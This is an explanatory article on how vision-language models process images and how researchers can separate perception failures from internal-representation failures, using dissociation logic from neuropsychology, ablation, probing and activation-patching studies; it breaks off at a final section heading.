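# Separating failures of perception from failures of internal representation in multimodal models

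## How multimodal models process images, and what an imagined representation could be

A multimodal model is a neural network that handles more than one kind of data. The most common kind is the vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text as output. A user can, for example, upload a photograph of a fuse box and ask which switch is off. Such models can get simple things wrong, and we can learn little about the cause from the wrong answer alone. The network may never have captured the position of the switch, or it may have captured it well enough but then lost it, drawn the wrong conclusion from it, or written something else.

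To separate failures to perceive a picture from failures to hold and use an internal representation of it, researchers can test a model on the same content twice, once as a picture and once as a description from which the model must build its own representation. How much they can conclude from the comparison depends on what happens inside the model in each case.

### From pixels to a written answer

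For example, Gemma 3, a family of openly downloadable models from Google, cuts a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. A vision encoder, the network that turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers), then processes the patches. Gemma 3's encoder, SigLIP, has about 417 million parameters according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The model averages neighbouring vectors to reduce the grid to 16 by 16, and a projector, here a single linear map, converts each of the 256 remaining vectors to the length that the language model uses for words. The resulting vectors are called image tokens, and the language model processes them alongside the text. Each image token represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels.

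The language model's input is a single row of vectors that joins the image tokens to the words of the question. The model is a stack of layers, 34 of them in the version that *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines. In each layer, an operation called attention lets one position draw on information at others, so the words "which switch" can pick up information from the image tokens that cover the switch. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next word, picks a word, adds it to the row and repeats. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same process for LLaVA-More, which joins a different encoder to Meta's Llama 3.1.

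The whole path fits in one formula, which comes from Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*:

VLM(x, σ) = LM(FLAT(CONN(ψ(x)), φ(σ)))

Here x is the image, ψ is the vision encoder, and CONN is the projector. The text is σ, and φ turns it into vectors. FLAT joins the image and text vectors into one sequence, and LM is the language model.

In that row, the image usually comes before the question. In many of these models, text tokens can attend to image tokens but not the reverse, so the question cannot alter the image tokens. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, point out that the stored image vectors are therefore purely visual. If the encoder dropped a detail, the question cannot recover it.

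Some models depart from this layout. Llama 3.2 feeds the encoder's vectors in through extra attention layers instead of placing them in the row. Gemma 4 12B has no vision encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes replacing a 550-million-parameter encoder with a single matrix multiplication, which has 35 million parameters and sends nearly raw patches into the language model.

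A model without a separate image encoder still has to encode images somewhere. To find out where, Ogata and Nakashima (2026), in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, trained simple classifiers to identify which of 31 concepts a picture showed, using the image tokens' vectors at each layer. In Gemma 4 12B, which has no separate encoder, accuracy was 8.4% at the input to the language model and peaked at 95.5% at layer 21. In Qwen3-VL, which has one, accuracy was already 94.2% at the input. So the early and middle layers of Gemma's language model do much of what a separate encoder does in other models, and "encoding" is better understood as a function than as a component.

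### Models that also generate images

A unified model both interprets and generates images with a shared language-model backbone. It may process input images in the same way as described above, but it needs another method to generate them, because a language model chooses from a finite vocabulary and a picture is not made of words. *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the existing solutions into autoregressive models, which produce a picture piece by piece, as they would a sentence; diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps; and hybrids of the two.

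DeepSeek's Janus-Pro is an autoregressive model that interprets images with a SigLIP encoder and an adaptor. It generates images with an image tokenizer, a network that represents an image as entries from a fixed codebook of 16,384. The backbone predicts these entries one at a time through an output layer reserved for images, and a 384-by-384-pixel image takes 576 of them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep the two routes separate in *Janus-Pro* because interpreting and generating images call for different representations. Chameleon, an earlier model, uses one tokenizer for both, a compromise that *Janus* (2024), the paper on Janus-Pro's predecessor, says weakens understanding.

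Hybrprid models differ in how closely they tie image generation to the backbone. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) explains that in BAGEL, a single transformer processes text and image together and generates the image by diffusion. In Qwen-Image, a vision-language model produces vectors and passes them to a separate diffusion network. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model that uses a 27 by 27 grid of discrete image tokens, which a diffusion decoder turns into pixels. The decoder never receives the text, so anything the image gets right about the request must already be in those 729 tokens.

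These details determine what a drawing can be evidence of. A bad picture from Qwen-Image may be due to the diffusion network, even if the language model is working correctly. A good picture from Janus-Pro doesn't show that its vision encoder works, because the model doesn't use that encoder to draw.

### The same content given only in words

When the prompt has no picture, only text such as "Imagine a capital D turned on its side, with the flat edge at the bottom. What does it look like?", the formula has no x, so neither ψ nor CONN runs and the row contains only φ(σ). The vision encoder is not used, and the model makes no image tokens. The shape of the letter, the effect of the turn and the resemblance to a dome all have to come from the sentence and the language model's trained weights.

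Pictures may have influenced a model's weights during training even if the encoder is idle during the run. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) note in *Same Task, Different Circuits* that Gemma 3's language model was trained on visual prompts from the beginning, while Qwen2-VL's started as a text-only model. Millions of pictures may have shaped how a network handles a sentence about the letter D. We can therefore safely claim only that an imagery task given in words bypasses the encoder.

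The imagined D could be in the language model's vectors, at the positions of the words or at later positions. It could be in text that the model writes before answering ("the flat side is now at the bottom"); Gemma 4 has a mode that produces such reasoning. A unified model could also draw the letter and feed the drawing back in through its encoder, which would turn a task that began with words partly into a task of perception.

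### Four places where an answer can go wrong

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible sources of error into the visual component, the language component, and the transfer between them. It helps to divide the language component further, into changing the content and stating it. This gives four failure points, or stages at which needed information is lost or goes unused: encoding, transfer, transformation and report.

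Suppose someone photographs a restaurant menu and asks what the soup costs. If the encoder's vectors don't capture the small digits, the failure is in encoding, and later stages can't repair it. The effect can be large. Google DeepMind tested its Gemma 4 models with up to 1,120 image tokens per picture and again with up to 280. With the lower limit, the 12B model's score on InfographicVQA, which asks about text-heavy graphics, fell from 88.4 to 58.7. Its score on MMMU Pro, a set of problems from many academic subjects, fell only from 69.1 to 67.7. The model was the same both times, so the 30-point drop on the graphics must come from how much visual detail it received.

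Transfer fails when the encoder captures information but the language model does not receive it in a usable form. With a photograph of a gas meter, the encoder's vectors might distinguish a 3 from an 8 and the projected vectors might not. Li and colleagues tried to measure such losses by checking whether each image kept the same nearest neighbours among other images after projection. Typically 40 to 60% of the neighbours changed. This is weaker evidence of loss than it seems, because a projector can rearrange information without destroying it. In Qwen2.5-VL, nearly 90% of the neighbours changed, but the projected vectors were better than the originals at retrieving matching bird photographs. The share of searches with a match among the top five results rose from 11.7% to 26.4%.

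Reading a clock in a mirror requires a transformation. A model may capture the hands exactly as they appear but fail to flip them, and so give the wrong time. The corresponding mistake with the imagined D is turning the letter the wrong way.

The last stage is report, which can fail even when the internal representation is correct. A model shown a banana that someone has painted blue might encode "blue" in its internal vectors and still write "yellow", because bananas are usually yellow. Failures of this general kind seem to occur. Liu and colleagues found that in 33.3% of the Art Style questions in BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, the language model contained the correct information but did not bring it to the output.

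The stages are not independent. A slightly blurred encoding of a letter may be good enough for the model to name the letter but not to rotate it, and the error will then look like a failure of transformation.

### Perception, imagery and simulation tests

In a perception test, the model receives an image and answers a question about what is in it. For example, it might receive a picture of a D lying on its flat edge with the question "Which letter is this?" In an imagery test, the model never sees the content and must build it from words or memory, as with the typed request about the D. In a simulation test, the model must say how a shown or described scene changes, such as what a pictured D would look like after a quarter turn.

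Each kind of test relies on different stages of processing. A perception test depends on encoding, transfer and report, and in simple cases needs little transformation. An imagery test given in words skips encoding and transfer. A simulation test that starts from a picture needs all four stages, so a failure on it is the hardest to interpret. A model that fails one kind of test and passes another shows a single dissociation. If a second model shows the opposite pattern, the two results form a double dissociation.

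### Tools for looking inside

Test scores alone rarely show which stage failed, so researchers also examine the model's internal activations. Much of this work looks at the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer of the language model reads and adds to. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, this vector is 2,560 numbers long. Image tokens and words share this space, so a researcher can search it for traces of a letter D whether the model was given the D as pixels or in a sentence.

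A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a known quantity from a model's internal vectors. Tartaglini and colleagues trained probes to recover the coordinates of a coloured shape in a scatter plot, and tested them on 16 coordinate combinations absent from the training plots, so that memorising positions would not help. A failed probe shows only that the information is not present in a linear form.

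Ablation means removing a component of a model, or a direction from its internal vectors, to see which tasks the model then does worse. In practice, researchers often overwrite a component's output instead of removing it. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, replace the output with what the same component produced for a prompt with a different answer. If the model then fails at counting but can still do arithmetic, the component mattered for counting.

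Activation patching replaces internal vectors from one run of a model with those from another to find where information matters. Tartaglini and colleagues run a model on two scatter plots and copy the encoder's vectors for the area around a dot from one run into the other. If the model's answer then changes to the one that fits the plot the vectors came from, those vectors carried information the answer depends on.

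### Three senses of "internal representation"

The claim that a model "represents" a rotated D can mean different things. The weakest version is that a probe can decode the letter's orientation from the model's vectors. A stronger version is that the model uses this information to produce its answer. The strongest is that the information has a picture-like format, in which parts of the representation correspond to parts of the letter and preserve their spatial arrangement.

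A probe's success is not evidence that the model uses the information the probe finds. Tartaglini and colleagues note that their own probes may pick up features that the model ignores or uses for something unrelated. Ogata and Nakashima added random noise to the image tokens of Gemma 4 12B, one layer at a time, while the model answered the question "Is this alive?" about a picture. Noise at any layer up to 22 lowered accuracy to about 64.5%, the score for always giving the more common answer. Noise from layer 24 onwards made almost no difference, and accuracy stayed at 95% or more. By then the information needed for the answer had already moved to other positions. A probe might still read a lot from the image tokens at layer 30, even though the model's answer to this question no longer depends on them.

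Evidence that a model uses a representation does not show that the representation is picture-like. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who want neural network researchers to borrow neuroscientists' levels of analysis, give the example of a cash register, which adds prices and could do so in decimal, binary or Roman numerals. A model could likewise handle the D with a short list of facts, such as "straight edge left, curve right", and update the list to "straight edge bottom, curve top". Ablating that list would ruin the answer, as ablating an inner picture would. Whether human imagery is picture-like or closer to language is an old dispute. Even for images the model does receive, the grid of image tokens does not settle whether the format is picture-like. In the deeper layers of the encoders that Tartaglini and colleagues patched, information about a dot had spread to tokens far from the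 dot, so a token's place in the grid is an unreliable guide to its content.

None of the three senses implies experience. A phone's photo editor can store an image of the letter D as a grid of pixels, rotate it without error and use the result to light up the screen. The information is decodable, in use and in a fully picture-like format, but nobody concludes that the phone has a picture in its mind.

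## What a dissociation between two tasks does and does not prove

If a model can name a pictured letter D but can't work out what a described D looks like on its side, its perception may work while its imagery doesn't, but the two results alone don't prove this. Neurologists have drawn similar conclusions from patients with brain damage since the nineteenth century, and psychologists have argued for decades about when such conclusions are sound. Most of their arguments apply to neural networks too.

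A stroke patient who stops recognising faces but still reads well shows a single dissociation. This could mean that the brain handles faces and words in different places, or that recognising faces is harder than reading, so any damage would affect it first. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber argued that researchers need a double dissociation before they can claim that damage has a specific effect. In this case, they would also have to find a patient who recognises faces but can't read. AI researchers can compare two models instead of two patients, or one model after two different interventions.

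### Patients who lost imagery and patients who kept it

An architect, PL518, reported that his visual imagery was "gone" after a stroke damaged both sides of the back of his brain. Thorudottir, Sigurdardottir and colleagues (2020), in *The Architect Who Lost the Ability to Imagine*, asked him to picture things such as a friend or a rising sun and to rate how vivid each image was. He scored 18 on a scale from 16 to 80. Four other stroke patients, three with similar strokes and one a fellow architect, scored between 49 and 76.

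PL518 had severe trouble with faces and some trouble with colours, although he recognised objects within the normal range and read words accurately. Each of his clear visual deficits also appeared in at least one of the other four patients, all of whom still reported mental images. His visual problems alone therefore don't explain his loss of mental imagery.

The evidence for the loss is mostly his own report, which his performance matches only loosely. He scored 35 of 36 points when copying a complicated figure. Three minutes later, he drew it from memory and scored 18, which is within the normal range, although he left out some core elements. He could still attempt mental rotation, but it was slower and felt almost like physically moving things inside his head. In other cases, the evidence comes more from performance. Thorudottir and colleagues cite a patient who generally recognised things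 well but described an elephant as having a "tiny waist" and struggled to judge whether a grapefruit is larger than an orange.

Some patients show the reverse pattern. H.J.A. could not recognise objects or faces by sight and had lost his colour vision, but his imagery was relatively, if not completely, spared. *Unconscious Imagination and the Mental Imagery Debate* (Brogaard and Gatzia, 2017) reviews more such cases. One patient could vividly imagine objects, letters, colours and faces despite severe difficulty recognising them. Two others, blind from damage to the visual cortex, could still imagine the shapes of objects.

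### What perception and imagery share

These patients show that people can lose much of one ability and keep much of the other, but not that the brain has two entirely separate systems. Magnetic stimulation of the primary visual cortex, or V1, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, can disrupt imagery. Brogaard and Gatzia also describe experiments in which adapting to something visible affected people's ability to form a mental image afterwards. But some people with a healthy V1 have lost their imagery, and some without a working V1 seem to have kept it.

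Brogaard and Gatzia call the overall evidence inconclusive. Part of the disagreement may come from treating V1 activity during imagery as if it showed that imagery requires V1. V1 could be active whenever most people imagine something, and even contribute detail, without imagery depending on it.

A double dissociation can occur even when two tasks share a large part of their processing. In the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn's model, for example, perception and imagery share a "visual buffer", which receives input from the eyes during perception and from memory during imagery. A stroke that damages the route from the eyes removes sight but spares imagery, and one that damages the route from memory does the reverse. The buffer is intact in both cases, so a double dissociation may show only that each task depends on something the other doesn't. Many multimodal models have a route that only perception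 uses by design, because only pictures pass through the vision encoder.

Berardi (2025), in *Varieties of imagery and perception*, gave 32 healthy young adults 15 tasks, each in a perception version and an imagery version. In one task they judged, for example, whether a deer or a bicycle is taller, either with pictures on the screen or after hearing only the names. In another they decided whether an X fell on a letter that was either visible or remembered. In both versions, the tasks formed two main clusters, one for the properties of objects, such as colour and shape, and one for spatial properties, such as location.

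This suggests that perception and imagery have a similar internal organisation. It doesn't show that either can fail without the other, or that they share mechanisms. Berardi correlated the perception tasks with one another and the imagery tasks with one another, and two separate systems could have the same internal division. The correlations are also imprecise. With 32 people, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.66. Some of the paired tasks also differ in more than whether the content is visible. In the imagery version of the rotation task, participants saw the shape on the screen and had to turn it in their heads, so the task tests simulation.

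Giving two tasks the same content doesn't make them equally difficult either. Berardi (2026), in *Age-related differences in perceptual and mental imagery abilities*, gave the same battery to 32 people aged 60 to 73. On the difficult trials of one letter task, they made errors 1.17% of the time when the letter was visible and 17.58% when they had to remember it. On the easy trials, the figures were 0.39% and 5.47%. The error rate was therefore less than one percentage point higher on difficult trials than on easy ones in perception, but about 12 points higher in imagery.

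### One resource and two tasks

A single ability that serves both tasks could produce a gap in accuracy between them. Suppose that a perception test and an imagery test both depend on one resource, such as how precisely a model's vectors hold spatial detail, and that the imagery test needs more of it.

| r | Perception test | Imagery test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 15% |
| 4 | 88% | 25% |
| 6 | 95% | 40% |
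| 8 | 98% | 70% |

A model with r = 6 scores 95% on perception and 40% on imagery. It does worse at imagery only because imagery is harder. The example contains no separate imagery system, so anyone who concluded from these two scores that such a system was broken would be wrong.

Interventions can mislead in the same way. If removing a component lowers r from 8 to 6, the model loses 3 points on perception and 30 on imagery. The component supports both tasks, but it looks specific to imagery because the perception test is too easy to reveal the damage.

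Now suppose that model A scores 90% on perception and 50% on imagery, and model B scores 50% and 90%. Write P(r) for accuracy on perception and I(r) for accuracy on imagery, and assume that neither ever falls as r rises. Then:

P(r_A) = 90 > 50 = P(r_B), so r_A > r_B

I(r_A) = 50 < 90 = I(r_B), so r_A < r_B

They can't both be true, so no single resource that helps with both tasks explains the scores. This holds even if the curves bend or flatten out, as long as neither turns downwards.

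The argument works only if the scores cross, with each model doing better than the other on one task. A much larger gap in one model is not enough. If A scored 95% and 70% on the two tasks and B scored 90% and 20%, their gaps would be 25 and 70 points, but A would be better at both tasks and could just have more of r, the single capacity that both tasks are assumed to depend on.

The crossing also has to be larger than chance would produce. Scores of 90/50 and 88/54 also cross, but a score of 50% on a 100-question test has a standard error of 5 points, so the 4-point difference could be due to chance. Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they compare one patient with a few healthy people. *Wanted* (2003) proposes statistical criteria for calling a single case a dissociation and warns against treating the average and spread of a small control group as if they were known exactly.

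### Explanations that survive a crossover

Dunn and Kirsner (1988) pointed out in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single process can mimic even a double dissociation. This can happen when the process helps with one task and hurts the other. For example, a model's tendency to fill in missing details could help it build a scene from a short description but hurt it when it should report only what is in a photograph. If model A has little of this tendency and model B has a lot, A could do better on the photograph task and B on the description task, with no second process involved.

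Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test, the reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij, commenting on their work, describe it as a stronger version of the double dissociation, sufficient to infer at least two processes. It requires a third case, so suppose model C scores 95% on both tests. Between A and C the two scores rise together, while between A and B one falls and the other rises. If r helps perception and hurts imagery, C must have the most r of the three because it is the best at perception, but also the least because it is the best at imagery. So a single r again fails to explain the scores, even if it can help one task and hurt the other.

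The stricter test still assumes that each curve goes only one way. Chatham and Badre (2014), in *How to test cognitive theory with fMRI*, note that researchers often assume straight-line relations between a task, a mental process and behaviour, when the real relations could curve or even change direction. Suppose that r is the amount of reasoning a model writes before it answers, and that both accuracies rise and then fall as the reasoning gets longer:

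| Model | Words of reasoning | Perception test | Imagery test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 90% | 50% |
| C | 500 | 95% | 95% |
| B | 1,000 | 50% | 90% |

These numbers are also invented, but they are possible. A model may need only a short answer to read a picture, while a long answer gives it more chances to contradict what the picture showed. One quantity explains all three models, so the two tasks need not use separate processes.

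The argument also assumes that each model's r is the same in both tests, which prompts can easily break. If the perception prompt asks for a one-word answer and the imagery prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, a model that reasons well in writing will look better at imagery. Another model may answer briefly regardless of the prompt. The two models' scores can then cross because of how the models respond to instructions. People's strategies cause a similar problem, since some people who report no mental images still solve imagery tasks.

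A crossover can also come from choosing cases after seeing the results. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with only one route and mechanism. They argue that such cases are just the tails of a bell curve. The same could happen on a leaderboard. If 40 models all had a true accuracy of 70% on both of two 100-question tests, the gap between a model's two scores would have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points by chance alone. The most lopsided model in each direction would typically have a gap of about 14 points, and together the two would look like a double dissociation. The obvious remedy is to retest the pair on new questions.

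### Dissociations that don't match the modules

Even a genuine double dissociation may not show that two tasks depend on separate modules. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, challenged the assumption that the mind is a collection of modules, each dedicated to one function. He considered patients with reading problems, some of whom have more trouble with concrete words, such as "chair", and others with abstract words, such as "truth". Researchers usually infer from such a pair of patients that the brain has a module for each kind of word.

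Plaut trained a single network to map the spellings of concrete and abstract words to their meanings, and *Commentary on Thomas* explains how it worked. The network had feed-forward connections, which carry information from input towards output, and recurrent connections, which feed it back. The meanings of concrete words had more features, so the network made better use of its recurrent connections when processing them and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections mainly hurt abstract words, while damage to the recurrent connections mainly hurt concrete words. But the network had no module for either kind of word, and random damage to the same set of connections could produce either deficit.

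The network did have two different parts, as the double dissociation suggested, but naming them after the tasks would be a mistake. If one ablation hurts a model's imagery and another hurts its perception, the first may have removed something like the ability to combine several facts from a text, which the imagery test requires more than the perception test does.

The opposite problem can arise in a system that does have modules. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system whose parts were known, and argues that double dissociations in a modular system need not reveal its actual modules, and typically won't. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general way to discover how the mind is built, and that each piece of such evidence has to be judged on its own merits. This seems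 right, but the crossover is still useful because it rules out a specific family of explanations, which a single low score can't do.

### Removing neurons and removing subspaces

Researchers can damage an artificial network in ways that no stroke could, and the result may depend on what they choose to remove. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied small recurrent networks with 256 units (artificial neurons), each network trained on 11 simple tasks. One task was to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. They looked for two parts of the network's activity, one for each of these two tasks, and removed each part in turn while the network ran.

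They summarise the outcome in a double dissociation index:

DDI = max( min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0 )

Here Δˢᵉˡ is the drop in accuracy on the task that a removal targets, and Δᶜᵒˡ is the collateral drop on the other task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one removal lowers accuracy by 40 points on its target task and 5 on the other, while the second lowers it by 30 points on its target task and 10 on the other. The index is the smaller targeted drop minus the larger collateral drop, or 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. It approaches 1 for a perfect double dissociation and is 0 whenever the larger collateral drop equals or exceeds the smaller targeted drop.

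Saha and colleagues compared three kinds of parts in networks with each of two activation functions, the rules that turn a unit's input into its output. The first kind was groups of individual units. The second was subspaces, meaning sets of directions in the activity, that a rotation can line up with separate axes. The third was subspaces that an invertible linear map can separate, with limits on how much the map stretches.

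| What they removed | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, most units specialised in one of the two tasks, so removing units worked well. In the tanh networks, most units served both tasks, so someone who removed only units would have concluded that these networks don't separate them. A more thorough search for the best grouping of units raised the index only to 0.08.

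A toy case with two neurons shows why the conclusions differ. Suppose that task A needs a number a and task B needs a number b. The first neuron holds a + b and the second holds a − b. If a is 3 and b is 1, the neurons hold 4 and 2. Silencing the first neuron leaves only the 2, from which neither number can be recovered, so both tasks suffer. Subtracting the neurons' average, 3, from each of them instead leaves 1 and −1, which removes a but keeps b intact. This works because the two numbers are stored in separate directions, each involving both neurons. A rotation is enough to separate them here because the directions are at right angles. When they aren't, separating them takes a more general linear map.

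A method that searches so freely might find a separation even where none exists, so it needs controls. In networks that judged either motion or colour, the learned maps reached an average index of 0.261. Random maps with the same amount of stretching reached 0.0009, and maps learned from shuffled answers reached 0.010. For pairs of tasks that share their core computation, the index never rose above 0.052 in any setting the researchers tried. These results are good reasons to think the method found real structure.

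However, the result covers less than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract also describes dissociations "under subspace ablation" in vision and language models, but the experiments on those models tested whether images or sentences close to each other in a subspace shared the right property, such as a picture's content or style. They didn't test whether removing the subspace changed what a model could do, a test that Saha and colleagues describe as a natural next step.

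If removing neurons from a multimodal model fails to separate perception from imagery, that is weak evidence that the two share everything. A report of a double dissociation from removing visual directions should include controls with random directions and shuffled labels.

### Inference from a missing component

Another approach uses a model known to lack a particular part. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) used it to study how people name pictures. According to a long-standing theory, people first choose a word by its meaning and then assemble its sounds. LLaVA 1.6, a vision-language model, can choose among words but has no stage that assembles sounds. If the theory is right, a damaged LLaVA should make errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", on the same pictures as patients do. Errors of sound, such as "mat" for "cat", should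 not show this picture-by-picture match.

The researchers added random noise to the model's weights and collected about 37 million naming attempts. They compared these with the answers of 88 people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, on the same 175 pictures. For six of eight response types, including correct answers, the pictures that gave patients trouble also tended to give the model trouble, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The two exceptions were similar-sounding real words, at 0.11, and invented words unrelated to the target, at 0.08. The researchers had predicted that these two would not match.

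This design has an advantage over studies of brain damage because the researchers know exactly what is missing. But the conclusion depends partly on two correlations being absent, and the data are less clear-cut than the headline result. The 95% confidence interval for errors of meaning (0.17 to 0.46) overlaps with the one for similar-sounding words (about −0.04 to 0.26). When the researchers damaged one layer at a time, the correlation for similar-sounding words peaked at 0.27. Errors that were invented words resembling the target did correlate between patients and model, at about 0.35, although the theory places them in the sound stage too. The researchers had made no firm prediction for these errors and explained the correlation afterwards.

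Some of the model's errors also had nothing to do with language. Yang and colleagues found that LLaVA misidentified pictures of simple objects, such as a ball, an iron and a rake, that the patients named easily. In both models and people, a naming test measures perception as well as naming.

A multimodal model given only text doesn't use its vision encoder, so comparing its errors on picture and text versions of a task can help test whether the encoder causes them. Suppose a model makes errors on pictured letters because its encoder confuses similar shapes, such as O and Q. Those letters should then be especially hard in the picture version, but not when the prompt names them in words. If the same letters are hard in both versions, the encoder is probably not the main cause. But some shapes may be hard both to see and to reason about, so item-by-item agreement is only suggestive evidence.

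### Requirements for a sound test

A test that aims to separate failures of perception from failures of imagery in a multimodal model should have:

- Matched content. Both versions should use the same objects, the same relations between them and the same questions. The description should give everything the picture gives that bears on the answer, and no extra hints.
- Matched difficulty. Researchers should use several levels of difficulty and avoid scores near 0% or 100%. If the scores of all models at all levels fall on one rising curve when plotted against each other, a single resource is enough to explain them. Blurring the pictures to make perception harder is a poor fix, because it puts the extra load on the encoder.
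- Matched response format. The answer options, the score for guessing and the instructions about reasoning should be the same in both versions.
- A second dissociation in the other direction, from another model or another intervention. If researchers picked the pair out of many, they should repeat the result on new items.
- A causal check. Removing or replacing the suspected representation should harm one task and spare the other, and removing a random part of the same size should not. In the motion and colour networks of Saha and colleagues, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion well, but removing it changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

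## The same problem given as a picture and as text

Suppose a model is given a picture of seven objects and asked how many are trees. It is then asked the same question about the list "book tree book cup cup ball tree". If it does better with the list, the difference between the two scores is the accuracy lost by using a picture. Because the question and answer stay the same, this matched-format design controls for content better than comparing a picture benchmark with an unrelated text benchmark.

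The text version tests language processing but need not test imagery. To count the trees in the list, a model only has to look for one word among seven, without working out what a tree looks like or where it stands. The list already has the content in the form the answer needs, so a model with no imagery could get every question right. A high text score and a low picture score therefore point to a failure somewhere between the pixels and the answer, but the model's imagery remains untested.

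### Five tasks in two formats

Nikankin and colleagues gave three open models five tasks, both as pictures and as text. The models had to count objects, do a sum such as 56 + 14, name the colour of an object from its place in a row, recall a fact about a famous person or landmark, and say whether a scene was happy, sad or neutral. For the fact questions, the text version gave a name and the picture version gave a photograph. The researchers excluded photographs that gave the answer away, such as one of a basketball player holding a ball.

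| Model (text / picture accuracy) | Counting | Arithmetic | Colour by position | Facts | Mood of a scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 79.3% / 70.9% | 99.2% / 67.6% | 86.8% / 74.2% | 73.5% / 68.1% | 97.4% / 92.6% |
| Pixtral 12B | 49.3% / 66.1% | 25.7% / 22.7% | 77.4% / 80.6% | 83.4% / 45.0% | 98.3% / 69.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.3% / 73.4% | 99.0% / 87.5% | 76.1% / 46.0% | 80.7% / 66.5% | 98.7% / 92.6% |

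Models score higher with text than with pictures in 13 of the 15 pairs, and the average gap over all 15 is about 12.7 points. The two exceptions are Pixtral on counting and on colours, where it scores higher with pictures.

Some of these pairs match better than others. The typed question about Dennis Rodman's sport gives his name, but the picture version requires the model to recognise him first, so a model could know his sport and still fail. The two formats also use different numbers of questions. Qwen2-VL, for example, answered 416 fact questions with names and 1,265 with photographs, so the gap doesn't come from an item-by-item comparison.

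### Different components with similar functions

Nikankin and colleagues examined whether a model uses the same components for both formats, where a component is an attention head or a single neuron at a given position in the input. For each task and format, they looked for a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for most of the model's performance.

They ranked components by how much the model's preference for the right answer would shrink if a component's output came from a prompt with a different answer. Making this replacement for every component would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effect:

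importance ≈ |(a′ − a) × g|

Here, a is the component's output on the original prompt, and a′ is its output on the other prompt. The slope g measures how strongly the model's preference depends on the component's output, averaged over five points on the path between the two prompts.

They then kept the highest-ranked components, replaced the outputs of all the others, and calculated how much of the model's behaviour survived:

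F = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

D is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one. The researchers measured it with only the circuit intact, with nothing intact, and with the full model intact. To take invented numbers, if D is 4 for the full model, −4 with nothing intact, and 2.6 with only the circuit intact, then F = (2.6 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6.6 / 8, or about 83%. They used the smallest circuit with an F above 80%, and checked it on questions they had not used to find it. On average, the text circuits contained 7% of a model's components and the picture circuits 15%.

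After a correction for chance, the two circuits for a task shared only 18% of their components on average. The overlap was close to zero at the positions holding the data (the list or the image), 12% at those holding the question, and 38% at the last position, where the model produces its answer.

Different components can still do the same job, so the researchers also built mixed circuits. For a typed counting question, for example, they could replace the text circuit's components at the question with the picture circuit's, and keep the text circuit's components at the list and the last position. Swapping components worked well at the question and at the last position, but failed at the data positions. Because the words in a seven-word list don't correspond one-to-one with a grid of image tokens, the researchers kept the swapped components active at every data position, but these components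 still did no better than random ones.

So once a model has taken in the data, it seems to handle the question and the answer in much the same way in both formats, though it uses largely different components for each. The important difference is in how it processes the list or the image.

### Moving image vectors to an earlier layer

As image tokens pass through the language model, their vectors gradually come to resemble those of the matching text. Nikankin and colleagues found that the resemblance becomes strong only in later layers, after the model has already moved the relevant image information to the question's token positions. They suspected that the image vectors take their useful form too late for the question positions to draw on them.

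The researchers tested this with a method called back-patching. They ran the model on a picture and recorded the image tokens' vectors at a later layer. Then they ran the model on the same picture again, replacing the image tokens' vectors at an earlier layer with the recorded ones. The remaining layers ran as usual, but started with the later version of the image.

Accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap with text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL on facts to 17.8 for Pixtral on the mood of a scene. On 3,000 questions about photographs from VQAv2, a standard benchmark, the three models gained between 3.2 and 4.6 points.

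This points to transfer to the language model as a source of error. The second run receives no new information about the picture, because the recorded vectors come from the same image and encoder. For the errors that back-patching fixed, the encoder's output must have been good enough, but the language model didn't have it in a usable form in time. The other two thirds of the gap could come from any stage, including encoding.

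The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried hundreds of combinations of layers and report the best one for each model and task. Back-patching also sends the image through some layers twice, so extra computation could explain part of the improvement. To check, the researchers back-patched typed prompts too, and the gains were smaller in roughly 79% of cases. But typed prompts often had little room to improve. Qwen2-VL, for example, already got 99.2% of the typed sums right. Better evidence against the extra-computation explanation is that repeating the procedure lowered accuracy in all but one of the model and task pairs, although the researchers attribute this to vectors becoming less and less like those the layers were trained on.

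### A second account of the delay

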